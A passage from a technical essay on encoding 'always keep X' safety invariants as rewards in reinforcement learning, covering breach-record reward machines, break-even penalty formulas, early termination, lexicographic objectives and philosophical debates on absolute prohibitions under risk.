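| Required chance of no breach | Reaches the port | Anchors forever | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.3% | 86.7% | 5.0% |
| 85% | 40.1% | 44.9% | 15.0% |
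| 65% | 66.9% | 0% | 33.1% |

At a required chance of 93.22%, the best policy reaches the port 16.0% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the older method's memoryless policy. This was the largest relative gain among the 12 limits tested, and some limits showed no gain.

### Requirements that need more memory

One bit is enough for an invariant, but some requirements need more. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, the reward machine needs three states, for no visit, one visit and more than one visit. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that for every "ω-regular" requirement, meaning any requirement that a finite automaton can check on infinite histories, there is a finite reward machine that works. This class includes "always", "at least once", "infinitely often" and "from some point on".

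The construction first runs the automaton alongside the plant. It then searches for loops in which the plant can stay forever while satisfying the requirement, and assigns one action to each state in a loop. The controller receives a reward of 1 for each step inside a loop. If it deviates from the assigned action, it receives no reward from then on.

A designer who does not know which transitions are possible cannot list the loops in advance, so the machine also stores every transition that has occurred and revises its loops as new transitions appear. This extra memory makes the machine exponentially large. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even if not their probabilities, the machine can be as small as the automaton.

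"Infinitely often" shows why the general case is harder. Alur and colleagues prove that no machine that reads only labels can express it under averaging for all plants. A plant that returns to its band once in a million steps fully satisfies the requirement, but the rarer the returns, the less they can add to an average. The general construction solves this by also reading the plant's states and actions, which is unnecessary for an invariant because the label is enough.

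### No reward for recovery

With the breach record, every policy earns 0 forever after the first breach, so a controller that brings the temperature back within an hour earns no more than one that lets the plant burn. This is a serious drawback in practice. The ANO-1 reactor's specifications, for example, require the staff to restore the coolant pressure after a breach, and a reward that stops at the first breach omits this requirement.

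A designer could pay a smaller amount c for each step within bounds after the first breach. The average then becomes

ρ = P(no breach) + c · P(breach) · (expected share of later steps within bounds)

This rewards recovery, but it also lets recovery make up for a higher chance of breach. With c = 0.5, a policy that has a 92% chance of no breach and always recovers fully after one scores 0.96. A policy that has a 95% chance of no breach but never recovers scores 0.95. A smaller c would fix this case, but no positive c is small enough for every plant, because two policies' chances of no breach can be arbitrarily close.

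The designer can avoid the tradeoff by ranking policies first by their chance of no breach and using recovery only to break ties. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, 2025) provides a reward structure for this kind of two-stage ranking, but only for "absolute liveness" requirements, which no finite stretch of history can violate. This excludes invariants. The paper makes this restriction so that it can train a controller over a single uninterrupted lifetime. With a permanent breach record, such a controller would receive only zeros after its first breach and could learn nothing more from the reward, so training needs a way to reset the record.

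### When every policy eventually breaches

The other drawback is that average reward can't rank policies when none of them can get the hazard below some positive level h. The chance of surviving t steps is then at most (1 − h)^t, which goes to 0, so every policy has an average reward of 0. A policy that keeps a plant running for a year on average scores the same as one that keeps it running for a century.

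This situation is common. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies a plant whose controller is fixed and whose disturbances stay within a known range. It proves that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safety bounds contain a region that no possible disturbance can push the plant out of. Whether such a region exists depends on which disturbances are possible, not on how likely they are.

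The pendulum and the double integrator have such regions because the experiments cap the size of the random disturbances. Without the cap, a normal distribution would allow a disturbance of any strength at every step. The chance of one strong enough to cause a breach would be tiny, but it would never fall below some fixed level, so every state would score 0. The wind in the ship example has no cap, and the scores there are positive only because the ship can anchor or reach the port, after which the wind no longer affects it in the model.

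Discounted reward ranks the longer-lasting plant higher. Suppose both plants take hourly steps and have constant hazards, 1/8,760 per step for the one that lasts a year and 1/876,000 for the one that lasts a century. If each earns 1 unit of reward per step until its first breach and γ = 0.99999, the first scores 0.08 and the second 0.90. A different γ would change the scores but not their order.

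A designer who wants to keep the average can break the tie with the bias. When the average is 0, the bias is simply the expected total reward:

bias = P(τ > 0) + P(τ > 1) + P(τ > 2) + … = E[τ]

The bias is therefore the expected number of steps before the first breach, which is 8,760 for one plant and 876,000 for the other. It does not measure how much the lifetimes vary, so a plant that breaches immediately half the time and otherwise lasts 250 years would rank above one that always lasts 100 years.

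The bias also matters only when the averages are equal. Suppose an overhaul has a one-in-a-million chance of making the plant safe forever and otherwise causes an immediate breach. Its average is 0.000001, so it ranks above the plant that lasts a century. That ranking is correct for an invariant, because the other plant is certain to breach. Discounting with γ = 0.99999 reverses the ranking, since the overhaul scores about 0.00001 and the other plant scores 0.90.

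## How large a finite penalty must be

Averaging with a breach record ranks policies correctly, but most learning algorithms maximize a discounted sum. A designer who uses one of them needs a large enough penalty p. How large it must be has a definite answer if some policy keeps the invariant with certainty. (If every policy carries some risk, the penalty acts as a price instead.)

### Break-even penalties

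Since one skipped inspection earns 1 unit and its breach lowers today's return by p·γ^L, inspecting is better if

p > γ^(−L)

At γ = 0.99, the break-even penalty is 2.7 units for a delay of 100 steps and about 23,000 for a delay of 1,000.

The penalty must be larger if the breach brings a larger gain. Suppose the plant has a bypass valve that the controller can open once. The plant then earns 1 extra unit at every step from now on, forever. L steps later, the temperature leaves the band for a single step, after which the plant keeps running with the valve open. The extra units are worth 1/(1 − γ) today, so the valve stays shut only if

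p > γ^(−L) / (1 − γ)

If the breach instead closes the plant for good, the extra units stop after L steps. They are then worth only (1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ), and the condition becomes

p > (γ^(−L) − 1) / (1 − γ)

The same condition applies to a controller that skips every inspection until the plant closes, provided that the plant earns nothing else. For L = 100, the three break-even penalties are:

| γ | One skipped inspection | Valve opened, plant runs on | Valve opened, breach closes the plant |
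|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37,600 | 376,000 | 376,000 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 273 | 173 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 1,105 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 1.01 | 10,100 | 100.5 |

When the plant keeps running, both low and high discount factors require a large penalty. At γ = 0.9, a breach 100 steps away keeps less than a thirty-thousandth of its weight, so only an enormous penalty can affect today's choice. At γ = 0.9999, the penalty must be large for the same reason as with the thermal fuse, since a permanent gain of 1 unit per step has a total discounted value of 10,000 units.

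The break-even penalty is smallest between these extremes, at γ = L/(L + 1). This is where the derivative of the logarithm of γ^(−L)/(1 − γ) is zero, so that L/γ = 1/(1 − γ). For L = 100, γ is about 0.9901 and the penalty is 273. Under the random-deadline interpretation, the task then lasts L + 1 steps on average, about as long as the delay. Even at this best discount factor, the penalty must be about 2.7 times L, or roughly 2,700 for a delay of 1,000 steps. The designer may not be free to choose γ to minimize the penalty, because γ also determines how the controller weighs early profits against late ones.

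If the breach closes the plant, the break-even penalty falls toward L as γ rises. The increase at high γ therefore comes from what the plant earns after the breach.

### A finite penalty that is always enough

These calculations cover one temptation at a time. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a single finite penalty can outweigh every temptation in a plant at once. Their main assumptions are that the dynamics are deterministic and that a plant outside the viability kernel can last at most F steps before it breaches. They also assume that rewards are bounded and that a failure ends the run.

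The second assumption always holds in a deterministic plant with finitely many states. A doomed plant can never return to a state it has already visited, since it could then repeat that loop forever without a breach. Continuous models can violate the assumption. For example, a standard model of walking robots has states from which a fall is unavoidable but takes infinitely many steps. Massiani and colleagues reply that real robots do not behave this way, and that a model can be good enough for control even if it is wrong about how long a fall takes.

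Their Theorem 2 states that every penalty above the following threshold works:

p₀ = γ^(−F) · [ M · (1 − γ^(F+1)) / (1 − γ) + Δ/γ − V₀ ]

- M is the highest reward that a doomed plant can earn in one step. The fraction after it adds up F + 1 discounted steps, so the product is the most that a doomed plant can earn before its time runs out.
- Δ is the largest immediate advantage of an unsafe action. It equals the highest reward for any action that fails to keep the plant viable, minus the lowest reward for any action that does.
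- V₀ is the value of the worst viable state, assuming that the controller behaves as well as it can from there without ever breaching.
- γ^(−F) makes up for the discounting of a penalty that arrives F steps late.

The proof compares the best doomed state with the worst viable one. A doomed plant must incur the penalty within F steps, so its value falls without limit as p grows. A viable plant can always follow a safe policy, which never incurs the penalty, so its value never falls below V₀. At some finite p, even the unsafe action with the highest reward is worth less than the safe action with the lowest. Solving this inequality for p gives the formula.

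We can check the formula on the plant that closes at its first breach, with L = 100 and γ = 0.99. A skip at step 0 leaves the plant doomed from step 1 and in breach at step 100, so F is 99. Skipping earns 1 unit, so M and Δ are both 1. Inspecting forever earns nothing, so V₀ is 0. The formula gives 174.2, and the exact break-even penalty is 173.2. They differ by 1 because the formula allows for a reward at the step of the breach.

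The theorem as stated doesn't cover the bypass valve that keeps producing reward after a breach, because failure there doesn't end the run. Massiani and colleagues remark that the result still holds with a higher threshold, since discounting limits the reward a plant can collect after a failure. That limit grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is why the required penalty in the table increases so quickly as γ approaches 1.

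### A robot on a shelf and a satellite in orbit

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot that drives along a shelf. If it crosses the ledge, it falls and breaks. It loses 1 unit of reward per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, where it can rest without losing more. While falling, it gains 1 unit per second. The reward therefore encourages falling, and only the penalty can correct this.

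In their main setting, crossing the whole shelf takes 5 seconds and falling takes 1. Discounting depends on a time constant τ, with γ = e^(−1/τ), so a reward τ seconds away keeps about 37% of its weight. A robot that starts at the ledge stays on the shelf if the penalty exceeds

τ · (2 − e^(−5/τ)) · e^(1/τ) − τ

For τ = 0.1 seconds, the required penalty is about 4,400 because the robot gives almost no weight to anything a second away. It falls to about 4.2 near τ = 1.5 and then rises to 5.4 at τ = 10. Without discounting, it would be 6, which is the 5 units the robot loses by crossing the shelf plus the 1 unit it gives up by not falling.

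The required penalty rises only mildly at long horizons here because the loss from crossing is limited. The robot earns nothing after it breaks, so the rise has a different cause from the one in the valve example. A longer horizon gives more weight to the losses on the shelf, which the robot can escape by breaking.

The second example is a simplified satellite with a thruster that pushes it toward or away from a planet. It fails if its distance falls to 1 or reaches 15, where it crashes or loses radio contact. The task is to hover at a distance of 10. The controller acts once a second with γ = 0.6, so a penalty 10 seconds away keeps only 0.6% of its weight. Massiani and colleagues computed the smallest safe penalty for several ways of rewarding the same task:

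| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 when the satellite is at rest at distance 10, otherwise 0 | Any amount above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 whenever the speed is 2 or more, minus the square of the thrust | 136 |

The first reward is given only in viable states. The second also rewards a satellite that is shooting past its target too fast to stop, which makes unviable states attractive. At γ = 0.6, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to only 2.5 after discounting, but the penalty has to be 111. The third reward makes some viable states unattractive, because a satellite may have to move fast or fire its thruster for a while to avoid failure.

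A designer who knows roughly where the viability kernel lies can add reward inside it or subtract reward outside it without ever increasing the required penalty. Like the satellite's second reward, the plant's reward for skipping inspections is harmful because it can keep accumulating after failure has become unavoidable.

### Overshooting, and what the designer must know

In theory, a designer who cannot compute the threshold can choose a much larger penalty. Once p exceeds p₀, the optimal controller never leaves the kernel and therefore never pays p. The value of every viable state is then the same whether p is 200 or two billion, and so is the best way to act there. Massiani and colleagues show that the resulting controllers are both safe and optimal for the original task, meaning that no other safe controller earns more. (Very large penalties do cause trouble in training.)

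The designer still has to know that the chosen penalty is above the threshold, which requires an upper limit on the delay and on the rewards of doomed states, and a lower limit on the value of viable ones. Massiani and colleagues admit that these limits are often hard to obtain. The delay matters most because it appears in the exponent. If γ = 0.99 and the designer believes that breaches follow within 100 steps, but some take 500, the designer will set a penalty of perhaps 3 units for one skipped inspection. It should be 152.

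Optimization theorists call a penalty "exact" if, at some finite size, it gives the same solutions as the constraint it replaces. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that penalties lose this property when the reward includes an entropy bonus, which many learning algorithms add to encourage random choice of actions. With this bonus, the optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, including the unsafe ones. A larger penalty can make the probabilities of unsafe actions as small as the designer likes, but no finite penalty makes them zero.

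For example, suppose the plant recovers after each breach, the controller chooses only between inspecting and skipping, and the temperature is 1. With L = 100 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 27.3 is ten times the break-even amount, but the optimal policy still skips about one inspection in 8,100. Each additional 6.3 units of penalty makes skips ten times rarer, but a plant that runs forever will still breach eventually. The remedy is to run the policy's "mode", which always takes the most probable action. The paper proves that the mode is perfectly safe when the penalty is above a finite threshold.

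### Other rules for setting the penalty

Thomas and colleagues give a simpler formula for deterministic systems. They treat a breach as permanent and charge c units at every step from then on. If every breach follows within H steps of the action that made it unavoidable, and rewards lie between r_min and r_max, then it is enough that

c > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the unsafe action earns r_max at every step until the breach and the safe action earns r_min forever. For the plant that closes, with L = 100 and γ = 0.99, c must exceed 1.73 per step. A penalty of 1.73 at every step from the breach onward has a discounted value of 173 units at the breach, which equals the break-even penalty in the table.

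This rule needs only three numbers and doesn't require the designer to know the value of any state. The paper's algorithm estimates two of them, r_min and r_max, from experience and updates c as it goes, but the designer has to choose the third, H. Thomas and colleagues also extend the guarantee to a controller that learns a model of its surroundings. The model must predict a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the controller must judge each action by the worst state in that set. The controller's choice is then safe wherever some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest possible return for a plant that stays safe forever.

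Random transitions call for a different approach. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, sort states into obstacles, goals and ordinary "background" states. Reaching an obstacle or a goal ends the task. All states of one kind give the same reward, and the designer chooses the rewards so that

r_obstacle < r_background / (1 − γ) < r_goal

The middle term is the value of wandering among background states forever, which must be better than hitting an obstacle and worse than reaching a goal. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities or the delay.

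This rule is easy to violate by accident. In a small grid world with γ = 0.9, Zhou and colleagues consider a reward of −1 for lava, −0.9 for ordinary squares and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever is worth −9, so ending the episode in lava loses less reward, even though lava has the lowest reward of any square. They also drew 1,000 random sets of rewards with lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to policies that were clearly worse than some other policy.

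The rule guarantees that the optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well at every point in time, both at having reached a goal and at having avoided obstacles, and better at some point. If there are no goals and a perfectly safe policy exists, the optimal policy never breaches the invariant, because any policy that risks a breach does worse than the safe one. But in that case all background states give the same reward, so nothing competes with the invariant.

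Once there are goals, a Pareto-optimal policy may take avoidable risks. Suppose a safe route reaches the goal in 20 steps, while a shortcut takes one step and reaches the goal with a probability of 90%, but otherwise hits an obstacle. Setting γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 for the goal, 0 for background states and −1 for obstacles satisfies the rule. The safe route is then worth 0.12 and the shortcut 0.72, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut despite its 10% chance of a breach. The safe route would be optimal only if the obstacle reward were below about −7.6, which the rule doesn't require.

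*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) also allows random transitions but drops discounting and considers only tasks that end. Its penalty is the range of the rewards times the task's "diameter", the longest the task can last on average, divided by the task's "controllability". Controllability measures how much a change of policy must alter the chance of a safe ending, and it is 1 in deterministic tasks. The penalty must also be at least as bad as the lowest ordinary reward. Optimal policies then have the lowest possible probability of an unsafe ending. For a plant that should run forever, the diameter is infinite, so the formula gives no finite penalty.

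| Rule | Transitions | What the designer must know | What optimal policies achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massiani and colleagues | Deterministic | Longest delay, rewards of doomed states, lowest safe value | No breach, and the highest return among safe policies |
| Thomas and colleagues | Deterministic | Longest delay, highest and lowest reward | No breach |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random allowed | Which states are goals and obstacles | Pareto-optimality, possibly with avoidable breaches |
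| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Random allowed, but the task must end | Range of rewards, diameter, controllability | Lowest possible chance of an unsafe ending |

### Ending the run at a breach

Many designers set no explicit penalty and instead end the run at the first breach. This also penalizes the controller, because it loses all the reward it would have received afterward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, for a reward-maximizing agent, ending the run is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

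Suppose the plant earns b units per step in normal operation, in addition to 1 unit for each skipped inspection. A breach that ends the run then forgoes b/(1 − γ) units. If the designer also subtracts p, inspecting forever beats skipping until the end when

p > (γ^(−L) − 1 − b) / (1 − γ)

With L = 100 and γ = 0.99, a plant that earns more than 1.73 units per step needs no explicit penalty. This is the same number as in the rule by Thomas and colleagues, because a reward of 1.73 at every step before the breach gives the same incentive as a penalty of 1.73 at every step after it.

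*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends episodes in this way and reports that doing so leads to the same optimal policy as an explicit constraint. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues add in *CaT* (2024) that this requires the lowest reward to be high enough, which a designer can ensure by adding a constant to the reward at every step. Locomotion researchers often include such a constant, called a survival or alive bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks because it already encodes the safety requirement.

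The bonus can also be too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step. A bonus of 1 worked best. With no bonus, the algorithm struggled to find a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the other rewards.

If normal operation loses reward, ending the run after a breach rewards the controller instead of penalizing it. Suppose fuel use reduces the reward by 1 unit per step, so b = −1. At γ = 0.99, running forever is worth −100. A controller that causes a breach three steps from now loses only about 3 units to fuel, before counting what it gained by skipping inspections. Ending the run is therefore worth about 97 units to it. For L = 100, the formula gives a break-even penalty of 273, the same as for the valve in the plant that keeps running, because avoiding a loss of 1 unit per step is worth exactly as much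 as gaining 1 unit per step.

Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for an idealized agent that knows its environment. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end its existence, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward is enough to switch the agent from the first behavior to the second. In a run that never ends, the same subtraction would not change the ranking of policies.

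In an example from Nangue Tasse and colleagues, an agent loses 1 unit per step and can reach its goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only the usual 1 unit, the optimal policy is to go straight there, because that ends the task sooner. The penalty has to exceed 2 units to prevent this. If the last step to the goal sometimes fails, the safe route takes longer on average and the penalty has to be larger.

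The same effect can distort algorithms that learn a reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it "termination bias" and traces it to the implicit reward of 0 after an episode ends. Positive rewards cause the opposite problem in tasks that should finish, because the agent gains by prolonging them, but this is harmless when the task is to maintain an invariant. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two three-state tests for termination bias, one with a reward of +1 at every step and one with −1. An algorithm biased toward ending early does well on the −1 test and badly on the +1 test.

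Some methods end the run after a violation only with a certain probability, δ. In Chane-Sane and colleagues' method, this means that a violation removes a fraction δ of the present and all future rewards, and δ grows with the size of the violation. For requirements that the robot must never violate, δ is 1. For the others, its maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If the plant recovers and normally earns 1 unit per step, then at γ = 0.99 a breach with δ = 0.25 removes 25 units of discounted reward. This deters the controller from skipping one inspection only if the breach follows within 320 steps.

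*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method conflicts with the common practice of using negative reward terms to discourage wasteful or jerky movement, because the factor 1 − δ shrinks those terms too. The study trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for its task and loses 3 for the power it uses, a net loss of 2. A violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the loss to 1.5, and one with δ = 1 removes it. Violations and high power use also tend to occur together, since both come from forceful movement, so the power penalty tends to shrink when power use is high.

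Their solution is to make every term positive or zero. They replace a penalty for using power ψ with a reward of e^(−ψ/μ), where μ is a constant. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power and shrinks toward 0 as it uses more. Losing reward can then never help the robot, but the delay still affects whether the loss is large enough to prevent a breach. At γ = 0.99 and L = 1,000, ending the run stops the plant's controller from skipping every inspection only if each step of normal operation gives about 23,000 times as much reward as a skip.

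## When some risk is unavoidable, a penalty is a price

The penalty thresholds for deterministic plants work because the optimal controller never incurs the penalty. If every step carries some hazard h that no action can remove, every policy eventually incurs the penalty, and the penalty only affects how much risk the controller takes beyond h.

In the plant, high output earns g extra units per step and raises the hazard from h to h + q. Suppose the plant recovers at once after a breach, so that a breach costs p and nothing else. High output then changes a step's expected reward by g − p·q, and the controller chooses it whenever

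g > p·q

This condition does not include h or γ because the gain and the extra risk come at the same step. With a penalty of 1,000,000 and an added hazard of one in ten million, the condition holds for any gain above 0.1 units. If g is 0.2, a controller that always runs at high output causes one extra breach every ten million steps on average, or about every 1,140 years with hourly steps. Over that time it gains 2 million extra units and loses 1 million to the penalty.

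A larger penalty reduces the added hazard that a given gain in output can justify, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. At p = 1 billion, a gain of 0.2 units justifies any added hazard below one in five billion. If a breach also closes the plant, the lost earnings add to the penalty. For a plant that earns 1 unit per step, they are worth at most 100 units at γ = 0.99, which is small compared with a penalty of a million.

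A designer who knows the plant completely may still find a penalty that puts safety first. If the only choice is between normal and high output, g is 0.2, and q is one in ten million, any penalty above 2 million keeps the controller at normal output. More generally, in a plant with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy minimize the expected discounted number of breaches, so other rewards only break ties. But the designer has to know q to find such a penalty. A new pump that offered the same gain with a tenth of the added hazard would raise the threshold to 20 million.

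If the controller can adjust output continuously, there may be no such penalty. Suppose a dial setting x, between 0 and 1, earns x extra units per step and adds x²/1,000,000 to the hazard. At p = 1 million, the best setting is 0.5, which adds a hazard of one in 4 million. At p = 100 million, the best setting is 0.005, which adds one in 40 billion. No finite penalty makes 0 the best setting, even if h is zero and the plant would be completely safe there.

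### The argument from continuity

Some designers would reject any rate of exchange. They want the controller never to accept a higher risk of a breach, whatever it gains in output. A short argument shows that no single reward sum can express this:

1. "Never for any gain" ranks a policy with a lower risk of a breach above one with a higher risk, however much more the riskier policy earns.
2. The continuity axiom of expected-utility theory excludes such a ranking.
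3. Every ranking by the expected value of one real-valued reward sum satisfies continuity.

Continuity is one of the four classical axioms that Bowling and colleagues start from. They describe it as requiring a break-even point, meaning that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

For the plant, let A be a year without a breach at high output, B a year without a breach at normal output, and C a year with a breach. Suppose a reward sum gives them 120, 100 and −1,000,000 units. A gamble between A and C is as good as B when the chance of C is 20/1,000,120, or about one in 50,000. If C is worth −1 billion, the break-even chance is about one in 50 million. A designer who means "never" has no break-even chance, because they prefer the gamble when the chance of C is zero and B when it is any higher.

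The third premise holds because the expected value of a gamble between A and C changes continuously with its probabilities, so at some probability it equals the value of B. Letting the reward depend on a record of past breaches does not change this, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which Bowling and colleagues build on, makes continuity necessary even for a utility that depends on the whole history.

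An "always keep X" requirement is consistent with continuity when it is the designer's only goal. It only distinguishes histories that keep X from those that don't, and the probability of keeping X is an expected value. A conflict arises when the designer also cares how much the plant produces.

### An infinite penalty

Making the penalty infinite avoids a finite rate of exchange, but it fails when every policy carries some risk, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. A policy that breaches once in a million years on average and a policy that never inspects anything then both have an expected reward of minus infinity, so the controller has no reason to inspect.

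If the plant does have perfectly safe policies, an infinite penalty separates them from the rest. But it still ranks all the risky policies as equally bad, which doesn't help a learning algorithm that has found only risky ones so far.

### Safety first, output second

Another option is to score each policy with two numbers and compare the second numbers only when the first are equal. This is called lexicographic order. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that expected utility can still represent preferences that satisfy the other classical axioms but not continuity, if the utilities are lists of numbers in lexicographic order.

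Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a condition under which two numbers are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a positive chance of it is worse than every gamble without it. They assume continuity only for gambles among safe outcomes. A safe outcome then scores (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome scores (−1, 0).

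The expected value of the first number is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. A policy with a 1% risk scores −0.01 and beats a policy with a 2% risk, which scores −0.02, whatever their second numbers are. Unlike an infinite penalty, this ranking works even if no policy is perfectly safe.

Shakerinava and colleagues also show how to compute the score step by step when a breach ends the run. The first number passes back unchanged from the later steps to the present. The second number is

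(chance of staying safe from here on) × (reward now) + γ × (second number of what follows)

A reward of 10 units followed by a 5% risk counts as 9.5, because it counts only in the histories that stay safe.

They also prove that in these problems, as in ordinary ones, some policy without memory or randomness is optimal from every starting state. But the proof requires a discount factor below 1 for both numbers, and the safety number above has a factor of exactly 1. A designer who wants this guarantee for an endless run has to discount safety too, which brings back the random deadline.

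No single per-step reward can reproduce the two-number ranking, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that already rank all policies alike. Skalse and Abate prove that if any such reward reproduces a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does too. With one reward for output and another for breaches, a weighted sum is a fixed penalty on breaches. They also show that a weighted sum cannot reproduce a lexicographic ranking outside the degenerate cases. Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, so a large enough penalty can still select the right optimal policies in a known plant.

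A strict ranking has a serious drawback of its own. Suppose one policy supplies a city with electricity and has a 1% chance of a breach over the plant's life. Another supplies nothing and has a 0.9999999% chance. The strict ranking puts the second policy first, giving up all the electricity to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Since two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, output would hardly ever affect the choice.

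The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls the equivalent view in ethics "implausibly fanatical" for this reason. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where one goal cannot be traded for another, which may be less common in practice. They cite earlier algorithms that allow some slack in the first objective before optimizing the second, but then the designer is again choosing how much risk to tolerate.

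### Absolute prohibitions under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have the same difficulty with absolute rules, such as "never kill an innocent person." Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked what such rules require of someone who is unsure whether an act would break them.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. The strictest is that an act is wrong if it has any chance of breaking the rule. Nearly every act has some chance of doing so, so the rule would forbid almost everything, including starting up the plant. The most lenient is that the rule applies only when a violation is certain. Almost nothing is certain, so the rule would almost never apply, and the controller could choose any hazard below 100%.

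The remaining answer is to permit an act only if its chance of a violation is below a threshold, such as 10%. Smith and Jackson's objection involves two skiers, each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. The moral theory requires shooting a deliberate killer but absolutely forbids shooting someone who is oblivious to the danger. Suppose each skier has a 6% chance of being oblivious, independently of the other. Each shot is then below the threshold, so the theory permits it, but the chance that at least one skier is oblivious is 11.6%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

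In the plant, this problem arises at every step. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per step, and the controller always runs at that limit. Over 40 years of hourly steps, the chance of a breach is about 30%. Over an endless run it is 100%, even though no step exceeds the threshold.

Applying the threshold to a whole series of acts does not work well either. Huemer points out that a court system that tries millions of people will almost certainly punish someone innocent, however careful it is in each case, so a limit on the total risk would forbid courts. If the limit applies to each juror's own record, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. One jury might need to be only 95% sure of guilt, while another needs 99% because its jurors have already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent.

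In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that the threshold should apply separately to each person at risk. That permits shooting both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% chance of wrongful death. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a war in one of several ways, all of which save far more lives than they take. With a 10% threshold, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. But the soldier may pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, because each resident of the ten then has only a 10% chance of dying. Applying the threshold to each person also fails if the same person faces one risk after another, as anyone who lives next to the plant does.

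Other philosophers try to fit absolute rules into ordinary expected utility by limiting how much all lesser goods can be worth together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 units, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never right, but an act with up to a 10% chance of killing one may be.

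A discounted reward lets the controller trade the risk of a breach against output. If output earns at most 1 unit per step and γ is 0.99, all future output is worth at most 100 units. A penalty of 1,000 then stops the controller from causing a certain, immediate breach for any amount of output. But a 9% risk of that breach has an expected penalty of only 90, so the controller will accept the risk to gain more than 90 units of output.

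Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If the certainty of a violation gives a reason of weight W against an act, then a chance of a violation gives a reason whose weight is that chance times W. This is the same calculation as the plant's p·q. He argues that justice and individual rights can still have enormous weight on this view, but admits that it would not satisfy some defenders of absolute rules.

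### A tolerated risk is not a penalty either

A designer who accepts that some risk is unavoidable may prefer to set a limit on it and maximize output within that limit. This constrained problem may seem equivalent to choosing the right penalty.

Suppose high output earns 0.2 units and adds a hazard of one in ten million, and the designer will tolerate an average added hazard of one in 40 million. The best policy within the limit runs at high output a quarter of the time. No fixed penalty singles out that policy:

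| Penalty | Best share of steps at high output |
|---|---|
| Below 2,000,000 | 100% |
| Exactly 2,000,000 | Every share from 0% to 100% is equally good |
| Above 2,000,000 | 0% |

Massiani and colleagues give a minimal example of this in *Safe Value Functions*. A controller can stay in a safe state and earn nothing, or leave, which earns a reward and leads to failure. They treat this as a single choice in which the controller leaves with probability θ. With γ = 0.1, the discounted reward and the discounted risk both equal 0.1·θ. If the limit on risk is 0.01, the best θ is 0.1. With a penalty p instead of a limit, the score is

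0.1 · θ · (1 − 0.1·p)

The best choice is to leave for certain when p is below 10 and to stay for certain when p is above 10. When p is exactly 10, every θ scores 0, so the constrained optimum ties with certain failure.

A theorem called strong duality guarantees that some penalty makes the constrained optimum one of the best policies. Massiani and colleagues stress that a learning algorithm may still find a different policy that ties with it. A finite penalty can, however, enforce a limit of exactly zero, because the controller can meet that limit by avoiding certain actions in each state. When perfect safety is out of reach, Massiani and colleagues recommend setting a limit on risk, and they expect that penalizing failures would make the resulting controllers worse.

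Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives an example where the best policy also depends on the probability of starting in each state. The example has two states, left and right, and two rewards. The controller must maximize the first reward while keeping the expected value of the second at 0 or more. In the left state, staying earns nothing, while moving right earns 1 unit of the first reward and loses 1 unit of the second. In the right state, the controller can only stay, which earns 1 unit of each. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

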